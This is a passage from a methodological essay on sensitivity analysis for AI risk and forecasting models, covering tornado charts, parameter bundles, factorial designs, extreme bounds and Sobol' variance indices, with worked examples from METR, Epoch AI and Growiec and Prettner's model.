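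The threshold also depends on assumptions about what safety compute achieves. Gan's baseline assumes that half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance through studying systems already in use. If that share is three quarters, the threshold rises to 75.2 percent, and at nine tenths it reaches 116 percent. At these higher shares, the lab learns little from additional safety compute, while slowing down still gives it more time to learn in ways that don't require dedicated compute.

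Varying the assumed probability of catastrophe changes the level of risk but not the threshold. The probability scales all hazard by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio of the two sources' hazard reductions. People who disagree strongly about the danger of AI can therefore agree on where safety compute should come from, provided they accept the rest of the model.

In a tornado chart of the threshold, the exponent on services would have by far the longest bar, at 197 points. But 176 of those points come from the low end of its range, and most of them don't affect the decision. Once the threshold passes 95 percent, capability research should be worthwhile in every case, so a threshold of 240 percent leads to the same decision as one of 98 percent. Changing any one of the exponent, the elasticity of research pace or the research share can make the decision go either way. The switching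 values are therefore a better guide to the decision than the lengths of the bars.

With the other settings at baseline, capability research should give up compute in every case if the elasticity of research pace is below 0.31, and customers should in every case if it is above 0.85. Similarly, research should always give up compute if its share is above 64 percent, and customers always should if the research share is below 42 percent. As evidence on the research share, Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development, and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025, and 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers.

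These figures fall on both sides of 64 percent. They overstate capability research because they include free users, the company's internal use and some safety work. The research share is therefore uncertain enough to change the answer, but better accounts could resolve much of that uncertainty.

The evidence on the exponent fits the baseline less well. If prices reflect the value of the last unit of service, an exponent η implies a price elasticity of demand of 1/(1 − η), so the baseline of 0.5 implies an elasticity of 2. Gan cites short-run estimates for language models of just above 1, which imply an exponent near zero. With an exponent of 0.1, the threshold is 59,989 percent. He cautions that customers may respond more to prices over longer periods, and he treats the exponent as a choice about how to value services. Still, the exponent is the only parameter with a market estimate, and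 its baseline value is the furthest from the evidence. Lowering it towards that estimate favours taking compute from research.

The table also shows why local derivatives would be a poor substitute. Lowering the elasticity of research pace by 0.2 raises the threshold by 35 points, while raising it by 0.5 lowers the threshold by only 22, so the effect per unit is nearly four times as strong on the low side. For the length of development, the results at 9 and 36 months are almost equal, but both are below the result at 18 months. An analyst who compared only the two ends would find a swing of 0.3 points and miss a rise and fall ten times as large, which a few intermediate runs can reveal.

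### Refitting or holding fixed

Changing one parameter alone can be difficult when the modeller has fitted others to targets. Gan chose his scale for research speed so that development at full speed takes 18 months. He fitted the hazard functions and the productivity of safety research to the forecasters' figures of 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent after a year's pause. If he changes the elasticity of research pace, development at full speed no longer takes 18 months. He can then either refit the other parameters so that the model meets its targets again, or hold them fixed and accept that it doesn't.

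Refitting the research scale is almost unavoidable when this elasticity changes. The scale constant has different units at each value of the elasticity, so keeping its number the same has no meaning. Gan measures compute in units of the lab's starting stock. If the research scale stayed fixed while the elasticity fell from 0.5 to 0.3, development in his model would lengthen from 18 to about 19.3 months. If he had instead called the starting stock 100 units, the same change would lengthen it to about 35 months, even though both calculations describe the same world.

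Gan accordingly refits when he varies the elasticity, the research share, the length of development or the growth of compute. When he varies the time-related share of hazard or the probability of catastrophe, he also rebuilds the hazard functions to match. When he varies the exponent on customer services, he leaves the research technology and the hazard functions fixed, since none of the three targets depends on how customers value services. He also holds the hazard functions fixed when he scales the productivity of safety research up or down.

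The effect of varying the productivity of safety research can depend heavily on whether Gan rebuilds the hazard functions or holds them fixed. Assuming that the year's pause leaves a 50 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 40 lowers the fitted productivity from 0.086 to 0.060 a month. Gan then rebuilds the hazard functions to keep the 75 percent target and gets a threshold of 62.0 percent, barely below the baseline. When he instead cuts productivity to a quarter and holds the hazard functions fixed, the threshold falls to 54.3 percent. At a tenth it is 38.2 percent, low enough for customers to pay in every case.

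Some of that contrast comes from the larger cuts, but the two exercises also assume different levels of underlying danger. With productivity at a quarter of its baseline value and the hazard functions fixed, the probability of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 percent to about 98 percent, because the safety research already under way achieves less. Refitting the hazard functions keeps that probability at 75 percent, which implies that the underlying dangers are smaller than the baseline assumed.

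Analysts should refit when they are more confident in the target than in the parameters that produce it, as they usually are when the target is an observed growth rate. A forecaster's judgment, such as the 75 percent, is no better supported than the assumed productivity of safety research, so it makes sense to vary that productivity with and without refitting and report both results.

Refitting to a target that lies close to the output can make a model look robust when it isn't. In the example model, if the analyst adjusted e_S after every change so that the lab's decision still cut hazard by 14 percent, neither e_T nor e_C would have any swing.

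Varying a parameter can also change the policy without the analyst noticing. For each exponent on customer services, Gan lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during development. That loss corresponds to cutting customers' share of compute from 45 percent to 27.6 percent with an exponent of 0.25, to 35.2 percent at baseline, and to 38.2 percent with an exponent of 0.75. Holding the loss of services constant is reasonable, but it moves a different amount of compute into safety in each case, so part of the exponent's effect comes from the change in policy.

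### Rankings in forecasting models

Models that forecast AI progress have many more parameters. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures model predicts when AI will fully automate a leading company's coding and what happens after that. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which evaluates AI systems, counts 33 parameters in it. The main sliders on the model's website control the five most influential parameters, so a visitor can do a one-at-a-time analysis by hand.

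The model extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the coding tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The parameter that stands out is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR, this factor alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to pin the factor down, and that such high sensitivity to it is a reason to build the model differently.

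The size of the effect depends on the baseline. With one model builder's settings, replacing accelerating growth of the horizon with steady exponential growth delays automation from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumes the faster doubling time of recent AI systems, about four months, the date is 2030. He also doubts that the other parameters should stay fixed, because a different growth pattern changes what a given horizon means and therefore how long a horizon full automation would require. This is the same refitting problem as before, except that there is no target to refit to.

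METR's simpler model has eight parameters, whose ranges METR describes as educated guesses. To rank the parameters, METR sets one to a series of values, draws the others at random from their priors each time, and records the median year in which AI automates 99 percent of AI research and development. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single baseline for the other parameters. In the example model, averaging L over the other priors in this way would leave all three swings unchanged, because L is a straight line in each elasticity and the priors are independent. In a curved model, averaging and using a single baseline can give different swings.

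The two parameters that delay the date most are the rate at which software improvements become harder to find and the slowness of automation, which sets how much more efficient AI software must become to raise the automated share of research from 50 to 73 percent. The split between labour and compute in research has little effect, even though it ranges from 0.12 to 0.35. Both inputs grow quickly in the model, so their relative weight hardly matters. An elasticity can be very uncertain and still have little effect on the result if the quantities it weights move together.

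Neither parameter moves the date very far alone. The slowness of automation is assumed to lie between 1.5 and 4.2, and the median reaches 2036 only if it exceeds 3.6. A value of 3.6 corresponds to a 37-fold gain in efficiency. The parameter for diminishing returns to software research ranges from 0.3 to 1, and a value of 0.9 still gives 2034. METR therefore concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

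An earlier model uses two methods in a similar way. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a report on how quickly AI might go from partly useful to able to perform any cognitive task. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the accompanying website. Epoch AI calls the site's page on the importance of each parameter a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. It recommends a separate simulation, with 10,000 random samples of the parameters, as the better summary.

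The site also repeats the whole simulation with a more aggressive prior for one parameter, the amount of computation needed to automate all productive tasks. Like METR's procedure, this changes one assumption while the others vary over their full ranges. Epoch AI did this for no other parameter, which suggests that the modellers already regarded this one as decisive. Epoch AI also lists it among the most uncertain inputs to its later model, GATE.

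### What the method misses

One-at-a-time analysis measures each parameter's effect with the others held at baseline, so it cannot detect interactions. In the example model, the swing for e_C is 0.16 with e_T at its baseline of 0.5, but it would be 0.32 if e_T were 1 and zero if e_T were 0. The tornado chart cannot show this dependence.

Switching values depend on the baseline in the same way. If the analyst had set the baseline of e_S at 0.1 rather than 0.2, all three swings would be unchanged, but e_T would reverse the result at 0.57 and e_C at 0.68, both well inside their ranges. The analyst would then report that any of the three elasticities could overturn the conclusion.

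In Gan's model, the productivity of safety research and the budget for lost customer services interact in determining where to take compute from. At the baseline budget, where customers may lose 11.5 percent of their services, cutting productivity to a tenth lowers the threshold to 38.2 percent, and taking compute from customers always causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research. If customers may lose 69.1 percent, the threshold at the same low productivity is 139.9 percent, and taking compute from capability research always causes the smaller loss. The larger budget leaves customers with so little compute that taking more causes a very large loss. Someone who varied productivity only at the baseline budget would conclude that weak safety research protects capability research from cuts.

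A related weakness is that the method explores little of the parameter space, as Saltelli and Annoni (2010) showed geometrically in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*. If every range is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0, the possible combinations fill a box. Only one parameter leaves the baseline in each run, so every run is within a distance of 1 from the centre, inside a ball that just touches the sides of the box.

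With two parameters, that ball is a circle covering 79 percent of a square. With three, as in the example model, it fills 52 percent of the box. For the eight parameters of METR's model the figure would be 1.6 percent, and for the 33 of the AI Futures model about two parts in ten million billion. Even these figures overstate the coverage, because the runs lie on only a few lines through the ball. The corners, where several parameters take extreme values at once, are furthest from the runs. In the example model, varying one parameter at a time gives results between a 35 percent fall in hazard and a 13 percent rise, while the full range is from a 43 percent fall to a 50 percent rise.

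The ranking may be right even though the analyst has left much of the box unexamined. If the parameters' effects simply add up, the lines through the centre are enough to work out the model's result anywhere in the box, however many dimensions it has. And if the priors put most of their weight near the middle, the extreme corners are less likely than their volume suggests. But the analyst can't tell from these runs whether the effects add up.

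In the 2019 version of their review, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reported that 42 percent of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the space of inputs properly. They found that practice varied between disciplines and attributed the problem partly to a lack of recognised standards.

### When one parameter at a time is enough

Varying one parameter at a time is much better at showing that a conclusion is fragile than that it is robust. One plausible change that reverses the answer is enough to show fragility, and that case still stands when interactions are considered. Gan's variations do this, since a research share of 65 percent is within the range of published estimates and removes any role for redeployment. But a conclusion that survives every individual change may still reverse when parameters change together. In the example model, changing either e_T or e_C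 alone from the baseline cannot raise the hazard, but setting both to 1 raises it by 14 percent.

One-at-a-time analysis can also suffice when only one parameter is seriously uncertain, because interactions among the well-measured parameters can then change the result only slightly. It also suits very slow models, since testing 33 parameters at both ends of their ranges takes 67 runs, including the baseline. The results can at least show which parameters to examine further, as long as the analyst does not discard the others merely because their bars are short. A parameter may have no effect at the baseline and a large one elsewhere, as e_C would if the baseline of e_T were zero.

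If someone will rely on the ranking, the analyst should use one more run to test whether the effects add up. In the example model, the changes that raise hazard are e_S to 0, e_T to 1 and e_C to 1. Separately, they add 0.277, 0.122 and 0.081 to the baseline L of −0.156, which predicts 0.324 for all three together, or a 38 percent rise in hazard. The run with all three changes gives 0.405, a 50 percent rise. The gap of 0.081 comes from the product of e_C and e_T. It is small compared with e_S's swing of 0.55, so e_S's first place is safe. But it is half of e_C's swing, so the analyst should not trust e_C's rank without a method that measures interactions. A single run can miss interactions that cancel each other at the combination of values tested, so a small gap suggests that the effects add up but does not prove it.

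## Moving parameters in bundles

A bundle is a set of parameters that the analyst moves together for a stated reason. Bundles are necessary in the example model because changing e_C or e_T alone cannot reverse the result, but changing both can. Each parameter has a maximum of 1. L is −0.075 with only e_C at its maximum, −0.034 with only e_T at its maximum, and 0.405 − 0.277 = 0.128 with both at their maximums.

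A bundle can have its own switching value. With e_S at its baseline, L is positive whenever e_C times e_T exceeds 0.684, for instance when both elasticities are above 0.83. If the analyst draws both from their priors, the product exceeds 0.684 in about 7 percent of draws, and a tornado chart doesn't show those cases.

### Reasons for forming a bundle

Some parameters belong to the same sub-model. In the example, e_C and e_T are the two links between slower research and greater hazard, so anyone who doubts that part of the model has reason to doubt both. *GATE* models hardware research with two exponents and a productivity constant. Epoch AI calculates the constant from the exponents and the observed growth of hardware efficiency. An analyst who changes an exponent without recalculating the constant also changes today's rate of progress, which is much better known than the exponents.

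Parameters can also share a cause. Suppose AI agents come to do most of the lab's research. The pace of research would probably depend more on compute, which raises e_C. If the agents also had new chances to do damage every month, more of the hazard would come from the passage of time, which raises e_T. An analyst who takes this scenario seriously should move both elasticities together and doubt that the priors on them are independent.

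Several parameters may depend on the same source. Epoch AI's starting values of λ for software and for chips both come from the Stockfish data. If chess is a poor guide to research in general, both values are wrong, and probably in the same direction.

The weakest reason to bundle parameters is that they move the output in the same direction. High e_C, high e_T and low e_S all raise the hazard, so setting them together gives a worst case. That can be a useful stress test, but their shared effect is no reason to expect the three to occur together.

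### Running a bundle and taking it apart

The analyst should write down the bundle, its values and the reason for choosing it before running the model. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, which can form 247 bundles of two or more. A search through all of them may well find one that reverses the conclusion, and it's easy to think of a reason for choosing it afterwards.

Next, the analyst changes every member of the bundle at once and leaves the other parameters at baseline. Changing them in stages makes it easy to stop at whichever stage gives a convenient answer.

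Finally, the analyst returns one member of the bundle at a time to its baseline. For the bundle of e_C and e_T, returning either one makes L negative again, so the reversal needs both. In the worst-case bundle, with e_S at 0 and the other two at 1, hazard rises by 50 percent. It still rises by 28 percent if only e_C returns to baseline, 22 percent if only e_T does, and 14 percent if only e_S does. No single member is necessary for this reversal, because setting e_S to 0 is enough by itself, and so is setting both e_C and e_T to 1.

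### Dividing a joint change between its members

Moving both e_C and e_T from their means to their maxima raises L by 0.284. The share of that increase attributed to each elasticity depends on which one the analyst moves first.

| Order | Added by e_T | Added by e_C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_T first | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.284 |
| e_C first | 0.203 | 0.081 | 0.284 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.284 |

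Whichever elasticity moves second appears to be the main driver. The same problem affects any chart that goes from one forecast to another by changing assumptions in sequence. An author can often make a particular assumption look important by choosing where to put it in the order.

The last row is the Shapley average, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. It averages each parameter's contribution over every order in which the parameters can be moved. Here, it gives each elasticity half of the 0.081 that appears only when both move.

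The equal split is a convention that no experiment could confirm or refute. It makes sense when the parameters have no natural order in which to change them. But if the lab had already measured e_C and found it to be 1, the relevant contribution of e_T would be the full 0.203.

A two-level factorial design avoids splitting the interaction. The analyst picks a low and a high value for each parameter and runs every combination. The example model needs eight runs, and the table gives L for each.

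| e_C | e_T | L with e_S at 0 | L with e_S at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.555 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.555 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.081 | −0.473 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.405 | −0.149 |

Raising e_C from 0.2 to 1 has no effect when e_T is 0 and adds 0.324 when e_T is 1. The average of these effects, 0.162, is the main effect of e_C. Half their difference, also 0.162, is the interaction between e_C and e_T. The main effects of e_T and e_S are 0.243 and −0.555. In this model the main effects have the same sizes as the swings in the tornado chart, so the extra runs add only the interaction, which the analyst can report separately.

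The number of runs doubles with every added parameter, so METR's eight parameters would take 256 runs and the 33 in the AI Futures model would take about 8.6 billion. A fractional design runs only selected combinations, but this can make an interaction look like a main effect. If the analyst runs only four of the eight combinations above (all three elasticities high, and each one high with the other two low), the main effect of e_S comes out as −0.39 instead of −0.555, because the design cannot separate it from the interaction between e_C and e_T.

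Moving parameters in bundles also reduces the number of model runs. If the analyst sorts 33 parameters into five bundles, a full factorial design takes 32 runs, and only the bundles that affect the result need to be split into individual parameters. Sampling methods can also be used to compute a single variance index for a whole bundle.

### A joint grid over risk aversion, growth and patience

With more than two levels for each parameter, a factorial design becomes a grid. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use one to ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The planner chooses between a world without danger from AI, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, and one where AI takes over the economy's main decisions and growth is much faster. The grid combines four levels of risk aversion, five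 growth rates under AI from 5 to 40 percent a year, and four rates of time preference from 0.2 to 5 percent a year.

Risk aversion, θ, works as an elasticity in this model. When consumption rises by one percent, the value of a little more consumption falls by θ percent. Utility has a ceiling if θ is above 1, but not if θ is 1 or less.

The table shows the highest probability of immediate extinction that the planner would accept when the rate of time preference is 3 percent.

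| Risk aversion (θ) | Growth of 5% | Growth of 10% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 19.5% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.00055% | 0.00085% | 0.00115% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5. Changing only growth from that baseline multiplies the accepted risk by 2.7, but only from 0.11 to 0.28 percent, so someone who ran just that test might conclude that growth hardly matters. At a θ of 1, the same change raises the accepted risk from about 9 to 45 percent.

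The contrast is sharper when the danger rises with consumption. In one version of the model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. With risk aversion θ at 1.5 or 2, the planner rejects AI at every growth rate on the grid unless the link between consumption and danger is almost zero. Faster growth makes AI more attractive only when θ is around or below one.

The cells marked "any risk below 100%" come from a combination of all three parameters. When (1 − θ) times the growth rate equals or exceeds the rate of time preference, the fast-growing future has infinite value, so any chance of reaching it outweighs everything else. These cells are better evidence that the utility function no longer gives meaningful answers than that a planner should accept near-certain extinction.

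Time preference interacts with risk aversion too. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. That holds at a θ of 1 with growth of 30 percent, where lowering the rate of time preference from 5 to 1 percent raises the accepted risk from 34 to 69 percent. But in their own results at a θ of 1.5, lowering the rate from 3 to 0.2 percent cuts the accepted risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. When utility has a ceiling, both worlds eventually get close to that ceiling, so a very patient planner, who cares mostly about the distant future, has little to gain by gambling on the faster-growing one.

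The direction also depends on the kind of risk. If extinction is certain but delayed, a more patient planner requires a longer delay. With a θ of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, the planner requires a delay of at least 118 years when time preference is 5 percent and at least 613 years when it is 1 percent.

Two of the three parameters on this grid are bundles. The rate of time preference can also stand for a constant background risk of extinction, which adds to it, and for population growth, which subtracts from it if the planner gives weight to the number of people. The grid therefore covers several reasons for giving the future more or less weight. θ combines risk aversion with reluctance to move consumption between periods. The chosen utility function ties these together, so the grid can't show which of them produces the result. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this limitation and name a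 more general type of preferences that would separate the two.

A joint grid also doesn't show the effect of anything held fixed across it. The model measures consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and the published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If it were 100 times the minimum, the same equations would give an accepted risk of about 6 percent in the preferred case, instead of 0.28 percent. Growth would also matter more, since at 5 percent growth the accepted risk would be only 2.4 percent. The finding that growth matters little when θ is above 1 therefore depends partly on the starting level of consumption, which the grid doesn't vary.

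### Preset bundles and the all-high mistake

Epoch AI's *GATE* sets the same kind of risk aversion at 1.45, with a range from 1 to 6. It cites a review of earlier estimates, which average around 1 in economic settings and much higher in financial ones. Across that range of evidence, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's grid goes from accepting a large risk to accepting almost none.

Users of *GATE* can change such parameters individually or load preset bundles, including sets of median, 5th percentile and 95th percentile values. They can also save and compare several runs. Epoch AI suggests themes to explore, each involving a few related parameters. One theme covers the returns to hardware and software research and the upper limits on efficiency. Another, the speed of automation, covers the compute needed to automate every task and the gap between that amount and the level at which automation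 begins to spread.

Unlike a thematic bundle, a set of values that all come from the same percentile may have no reason behind it. The first difficulty is that high parameter values don't always produce high outputs. In the example model, setting all three elasticities to their maxima gives a 14 percent fall in hazard, almost exactly the baseline result, because the high value of e_S cancels the effect of the other two. Setting all three to their minima gives no change in hazard. An analyst who ran only those two bundles and the baseline would conclude that the policy never does harm, although hazard rises in 22 percent of draws. In GATE, a high response of research to spending speeds up progress, while a high value of φ slows it down, so an all-high set could hide large effects in the same way.

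The analyst can fix this by choosing each value according to its effect on the output, but the resulting bundle may be extremely unlikely. Two independent parameters both fall in their top tenth in one draw in a hundred, and three do so in one draw in a thousand. The chance that ten independent parameters all exceed their 95th percentiles is about one in ten trillion.

The output is less extreme than those figures suggest, because other combinations can produce the same result. If the analyst sets e_C and e_T at their 90th percentiles and e_S at its 10th, hazard rises by 32 percent. About one draw in 200 gives a larger rise, which is more than one in a thousand but far fewer than the one in ten that a reader might assume from the label "90th percentile". An analyst who wants a 90th percentile result should take it from the sampled outputs.

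If the parameters share a cause, high values may occur together much more often than they would if the parameters were independent, and the bundle may then deserve a lot of weight. How much it deserves depends on the evidence for that cause.

### Leamer's extreme bounds

In the 1980s, economists had a long argument about changing many assumptions at once in regressions, where a researcher has to choose which explanatory variables to include. After Isaac Ehrlich claimed in 1975 that capital punishment deters murder, a series of papers showed how his result depended on the choice of variables and observations. Edward Leamer argued in 1985 that such checks were haphazard and confusing, and that researchers should carry out organised sensitivity analyses themselves. *ExtremeBounds*, a guide to software for his method, quotes his view that "a fragile inference is not worth taking seriously."

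Leamer proposed that a researcher choose a neighbourhood of alternative assumptions and find the full interval of conclusions they produce. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to be credible and the interval narrow enough to be useful. If only an implausibly narrow set of assumptions gives a useful conclusion, the conclusion is too fragile to believe.

Extreme bounds analysis applies this idea to a single coefficient. The researcher separates the other variables that certainly belong in the regression from those that are doubtful. The researcher then lets the doubtful variables drop out, separately or in any weighted combination, and finds the lowest and highest values the coefficient can take. Ericsson explains in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis* that the result counts as robust if the interval between these values excludes zero, and as fragile otherwise.

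With enough doubtful variables, almost every result becomes fragile by this test. Ericsson gives an example in which even a correct and precise estimate fails. The true effect of the variable of interest is 1, and a second variable, correlated with the first, has an effect of −3. With 100 observations, the full regression estimates the first effect with a standard error of about 0.12. Leaving out the second variable moves the estimate to −0.5, because the estimate then includes part of the second variable's effect. The bounds therefore run from −0.5 to 1 and include zero, even though the data clearly show that the second variable belongs in the regression.

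McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What will take the con out of econometrics?*, object that the bounds result from "highly arbitrary restrictions" between parameters. An extreme value may require the doubtful variables to combine in proportions that nobody has proposed. McAleer and Pagan, in a discussion paper with the same title, add that the method is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace.

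Leamer replied that a result should be called fragile if it depends on an incredibly narrow set of assumptions. He thought his critics' alternative was worse, because it tried models in a single improvised sequence and dropped variables according to arbitrary significance levels. He and Herman Leonard had already suggested narrowing the bounds by keeping only the values that fit the data reasonably well. That would deal with Ericsson's example, because leaving out the second variable there gives a very poor fit.

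The reply makes a convincing case that a result is fragile given certain assumptions, but those assumptions still need a defence. Modellers of AI risk are also in a weaker position than Leamer was, because they often have no data to rule out bad combinations. Where data exist, as for the ratio λ/φ, the analyst should use them to narrow the bounds.

In the example model, the extreme bounds are a 43 percent fall in hazard and a 50 percent rise, so the result is fragile over the full priors. It is more informative to find the widest ranges over which the conclusion still holds. If the analyst shrinks all three ranges towards the baseline in the same proportion, the hazard falls in every remaining case once the ranges are about 31 percent of their original width. That leaves e_C between 0.48 and 0.72, e_T between 0.35 and 0.65, and e_S between 0.14 and 0.26. A reader who can defend those limits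 can rely on the conclusion, but no measurement supports the limits for e_S.

Ericsson shows that a result can have narrow bounds, and so be robust in Leamer's sense, even when every regression compared leaves out the same important variable. If that variable is correlated with the one of interest, all the estimates share the same bias. Moving parameters in bundles likewise can't test for a bottleneck that the model omits.

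### Finding bundles from the runs

An analyst who does not know in advance which parameters belong together can use scenario discovery. The analyst samples many sets of parameter values, marks those that give the outcome of interest, and uses an algorithm to search for simple ranges that contain most of the marked sets and few others. Each group of ranges is called a box. A good box limits only a few parameters, so that people can understand it as a scenario.

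The table describes three boxes for the draws of the example model in which hazard rises. Their shares can be calculated exactly from the priors.

| Box | Share of all draws | Draws in the box where hazard rises | Share of all hazard rises in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_S below 0.1, e_T above 0.5 | 12.5% | 90% | 51% |
| e_S below 0.1, e_C above 0.6 | 12.5% | 78% | 45% |
| e_S below 0.15, e_T above 0.3 | 26% | 68% | 82% |

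The first box contains half of the harmful cases in an eighth of the draws. Replacing the limit on e_T with one on e_C gives a box of the same size that contains fewer harmful cases. The larger box contains most of the harmful cases, but the policy works as intended in almost a third of its draws. An analyst who wants a clear explanation would choose the first box, while one who wants to avoid missing harmful cases would choose the larger one.

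These boxes suggest a different bundle from the one at the start of the section. Raising e_C and e_T together can reverse the result while e_S stays at its baseline, but most of the sampled reversals combine weak safety compute with a hazard that grows over time. The search used these results to find the pattern, so the analyst should check it on fresh draws. The analyst also needs a reason from outside the model to treat the box as a scenario, for example that some dangers accumulate because safety research can't find them.

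## Sampling all the priors and dividing up the variance

Scenario discovery starts from a large set of random draws, and an analyst can use the same draws to rank the elasticities. In Monte Carlo sampling, the analyst draws one value for every parameter from its prior, runs the model on those values, records the output, and repeats thousands of times. The outputs approximate the distribution that the priors imply. In the example model, the log change in hazard, L, has a mean of −0.156 and a standard deviation of 0.183.

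The precision of an estimated share depends on the number of draws, N, not on the number of parameters. If a result occurs with frequency p, the standard error of its estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 1,000 draws, the estimate that hazard rises in 22 percent of cases has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which falls to 0.13 points with 100,000 draws. Extra draws reduce this sampling noise but don't correct a bad prior.

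### Dividing the variance

Suppose the analyst learns that e_S is exactly 0.3. The mean of L moves from −0.156 to −0.294, and the spread that remains comes from e_C and e_T. Before learning e_S, the analyst doesn't know which value will turn up, so the calculation averages over all of them. For an output Y and a parameter X, a standard identity splits the variance in two:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

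Var(E[Y | X]) measures how much the mean output varies with X. The other term, E[Var(Y | X)], is the average variance that remains once the analyst knows X. The first-order index of X is Var(E[Y | X]) divided by Var(Y), the share of variance that the analyst can expect to remove by learning X.

In the example model, this takes a few lines of algebra. Write each elasticity as its mean plus a deviation, so that e_C = 0.6 + c, e_T = 0.5 + t and e_S = 0.2 + s. Multiplying out gives

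L = −0.156 + 0.203·c + 0.243·t + 0.405·c·t − 1.386·s.

The priors are independent, so the four varying terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of a uniform prior is its width squared divided by 12, which gives 0.0533 for e_C, 0.0833 for e_T and 0.0133 for e_S.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_S | 1.386² × 0.0133 | 0.02562 | 0.765 |
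| e_T | 0.243² × 0.0833 | 0.00493 | 0.147 |
| e_C | 0.203² × 0.0533 | 0.00219 | 0.065 |
| Interaction of e_C and e_T | 0.405² × 0.0533 × 0.0833 | 0.00073 | 0.022 |
| Total | | 0.03348 | 1 |

The first three shares are the first-order indices. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' showed that a similar split exists for any model with independent inputs and an output of finite variance, with one term for each parameter, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. Many authors therefore call these shares Sobol' indices.

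A parameter's total index adds up every term that includes it. It is 0.169 for e_T, 0.087 for e_C and still 0.765 for e_S, which doesn't interact with the others. The three total indices sum to 1.02 rather than 1 because the interaction between e_T and e_C counts towards both.

A group index treats several parameters as one. For e_T and e_C together it is 0.147 + 0.065 + 0.022, which comes to 0.235 when the unrounded values are added. This and the total index of e_S sum to 1, because a parameter's total index always equals one minus the group index of all the others.

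The Shapley average from the previous section also works on variances. It gives e_T and e_C half of the interaction each, so their shares are 0.158 and 0.076. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes that when inputs are independent, a Shapley share always lies between the first-order and total indices, and the shares sum to one.

Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models*, use the first-order index to decide which parameter to investigate first. They use the total index to decide which parameters to fix at one value, with 1 percent as the practical cut-off. A low first-order index is not enough to justify fixing a parameter, as the yes-or-no version of the example shows.

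| Elasticity | First-order, for L | Total, for L | First-order, for whether hazard rises | Total, for whether hazard rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_S | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| e_T | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| e_C | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Learning the value of e_C alone would remove only 4 percent of the variance in whether hazard rises, but e_C is involved in 28 percent of it. A change in e_C can change whether hazard rises only when the other two elasticities put L close to zero, so its effect depends almost entirely on their values.

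### Estimating the indices by pick-freeze

Most models are too complicated for this algebra, so analysts estimate the indices from model runs. The usual method is called pick-freeze, because the analyst picks a parameter and freezes its value while redrawing the others. For a model with k parameters, it has five steps:

1. Draw two independent tables of parameter values, A and B, each with N rows and one column per parameter.
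2. For each parameter, copy table A and replace that parameter's column with the one from B.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the k mixed tables.
4. For the first-order index, pair each row of B with the same row of the mixed table. The two rows share only the parameter in question. Compute the covariance of their outputs across all rows and divide it by the variance of the output.
5. For the total index, pair each row of A with the same row of the mixed table. The two rows differ only in the parameter in question. Average half the squared difference between their outputs and divide it by the variance of the output.

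The table follows one row of the example model through the procedure.

| Run | e_C | e_T | e_S | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.367 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.190 |
| A with e_S from B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| A with e_T from B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.270 |
| A with e_C from B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.306 |

Replacing e_S changes L by 0.277, and half the square of that change is 0.038. Over many rows, the average of this half-square approaches 0.0256. Dividing that average by the total variance of 0.0335 gives e_S a total index of 0.765.

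Each row needs k + 2 runs, so N rows need N(k + 2). Harenberg and colleagues put the usual N at 1,000 to 10,000. METR's eight-parameter model would then need 10,000 to 100,000 runs, and the AI Futures model, with 33 parameters, would need 35,000 to 350,000. A group index adds only N runs, however many parameters the group contains, because the analyst replaces all of their columns at once. Sampling noise can make the estimate of a very small first-order index slightly negative, so it's worth repeating the estimate on resampled rows to see how much it varies.

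An analyst who already has a plain Monte Carlo sample can estimate first-order indices without any further runs. The analyst sorts the draws by one parameter, cuts them into slices, and averages the output within each slice. The variance of those averages, divided by the output's total variance, approximates that parameter's index. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, use a version of this slicing to analyse a climate model with 51 inputs, with no model runs beyond the original simulation.

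### Slow models and cheaper measures

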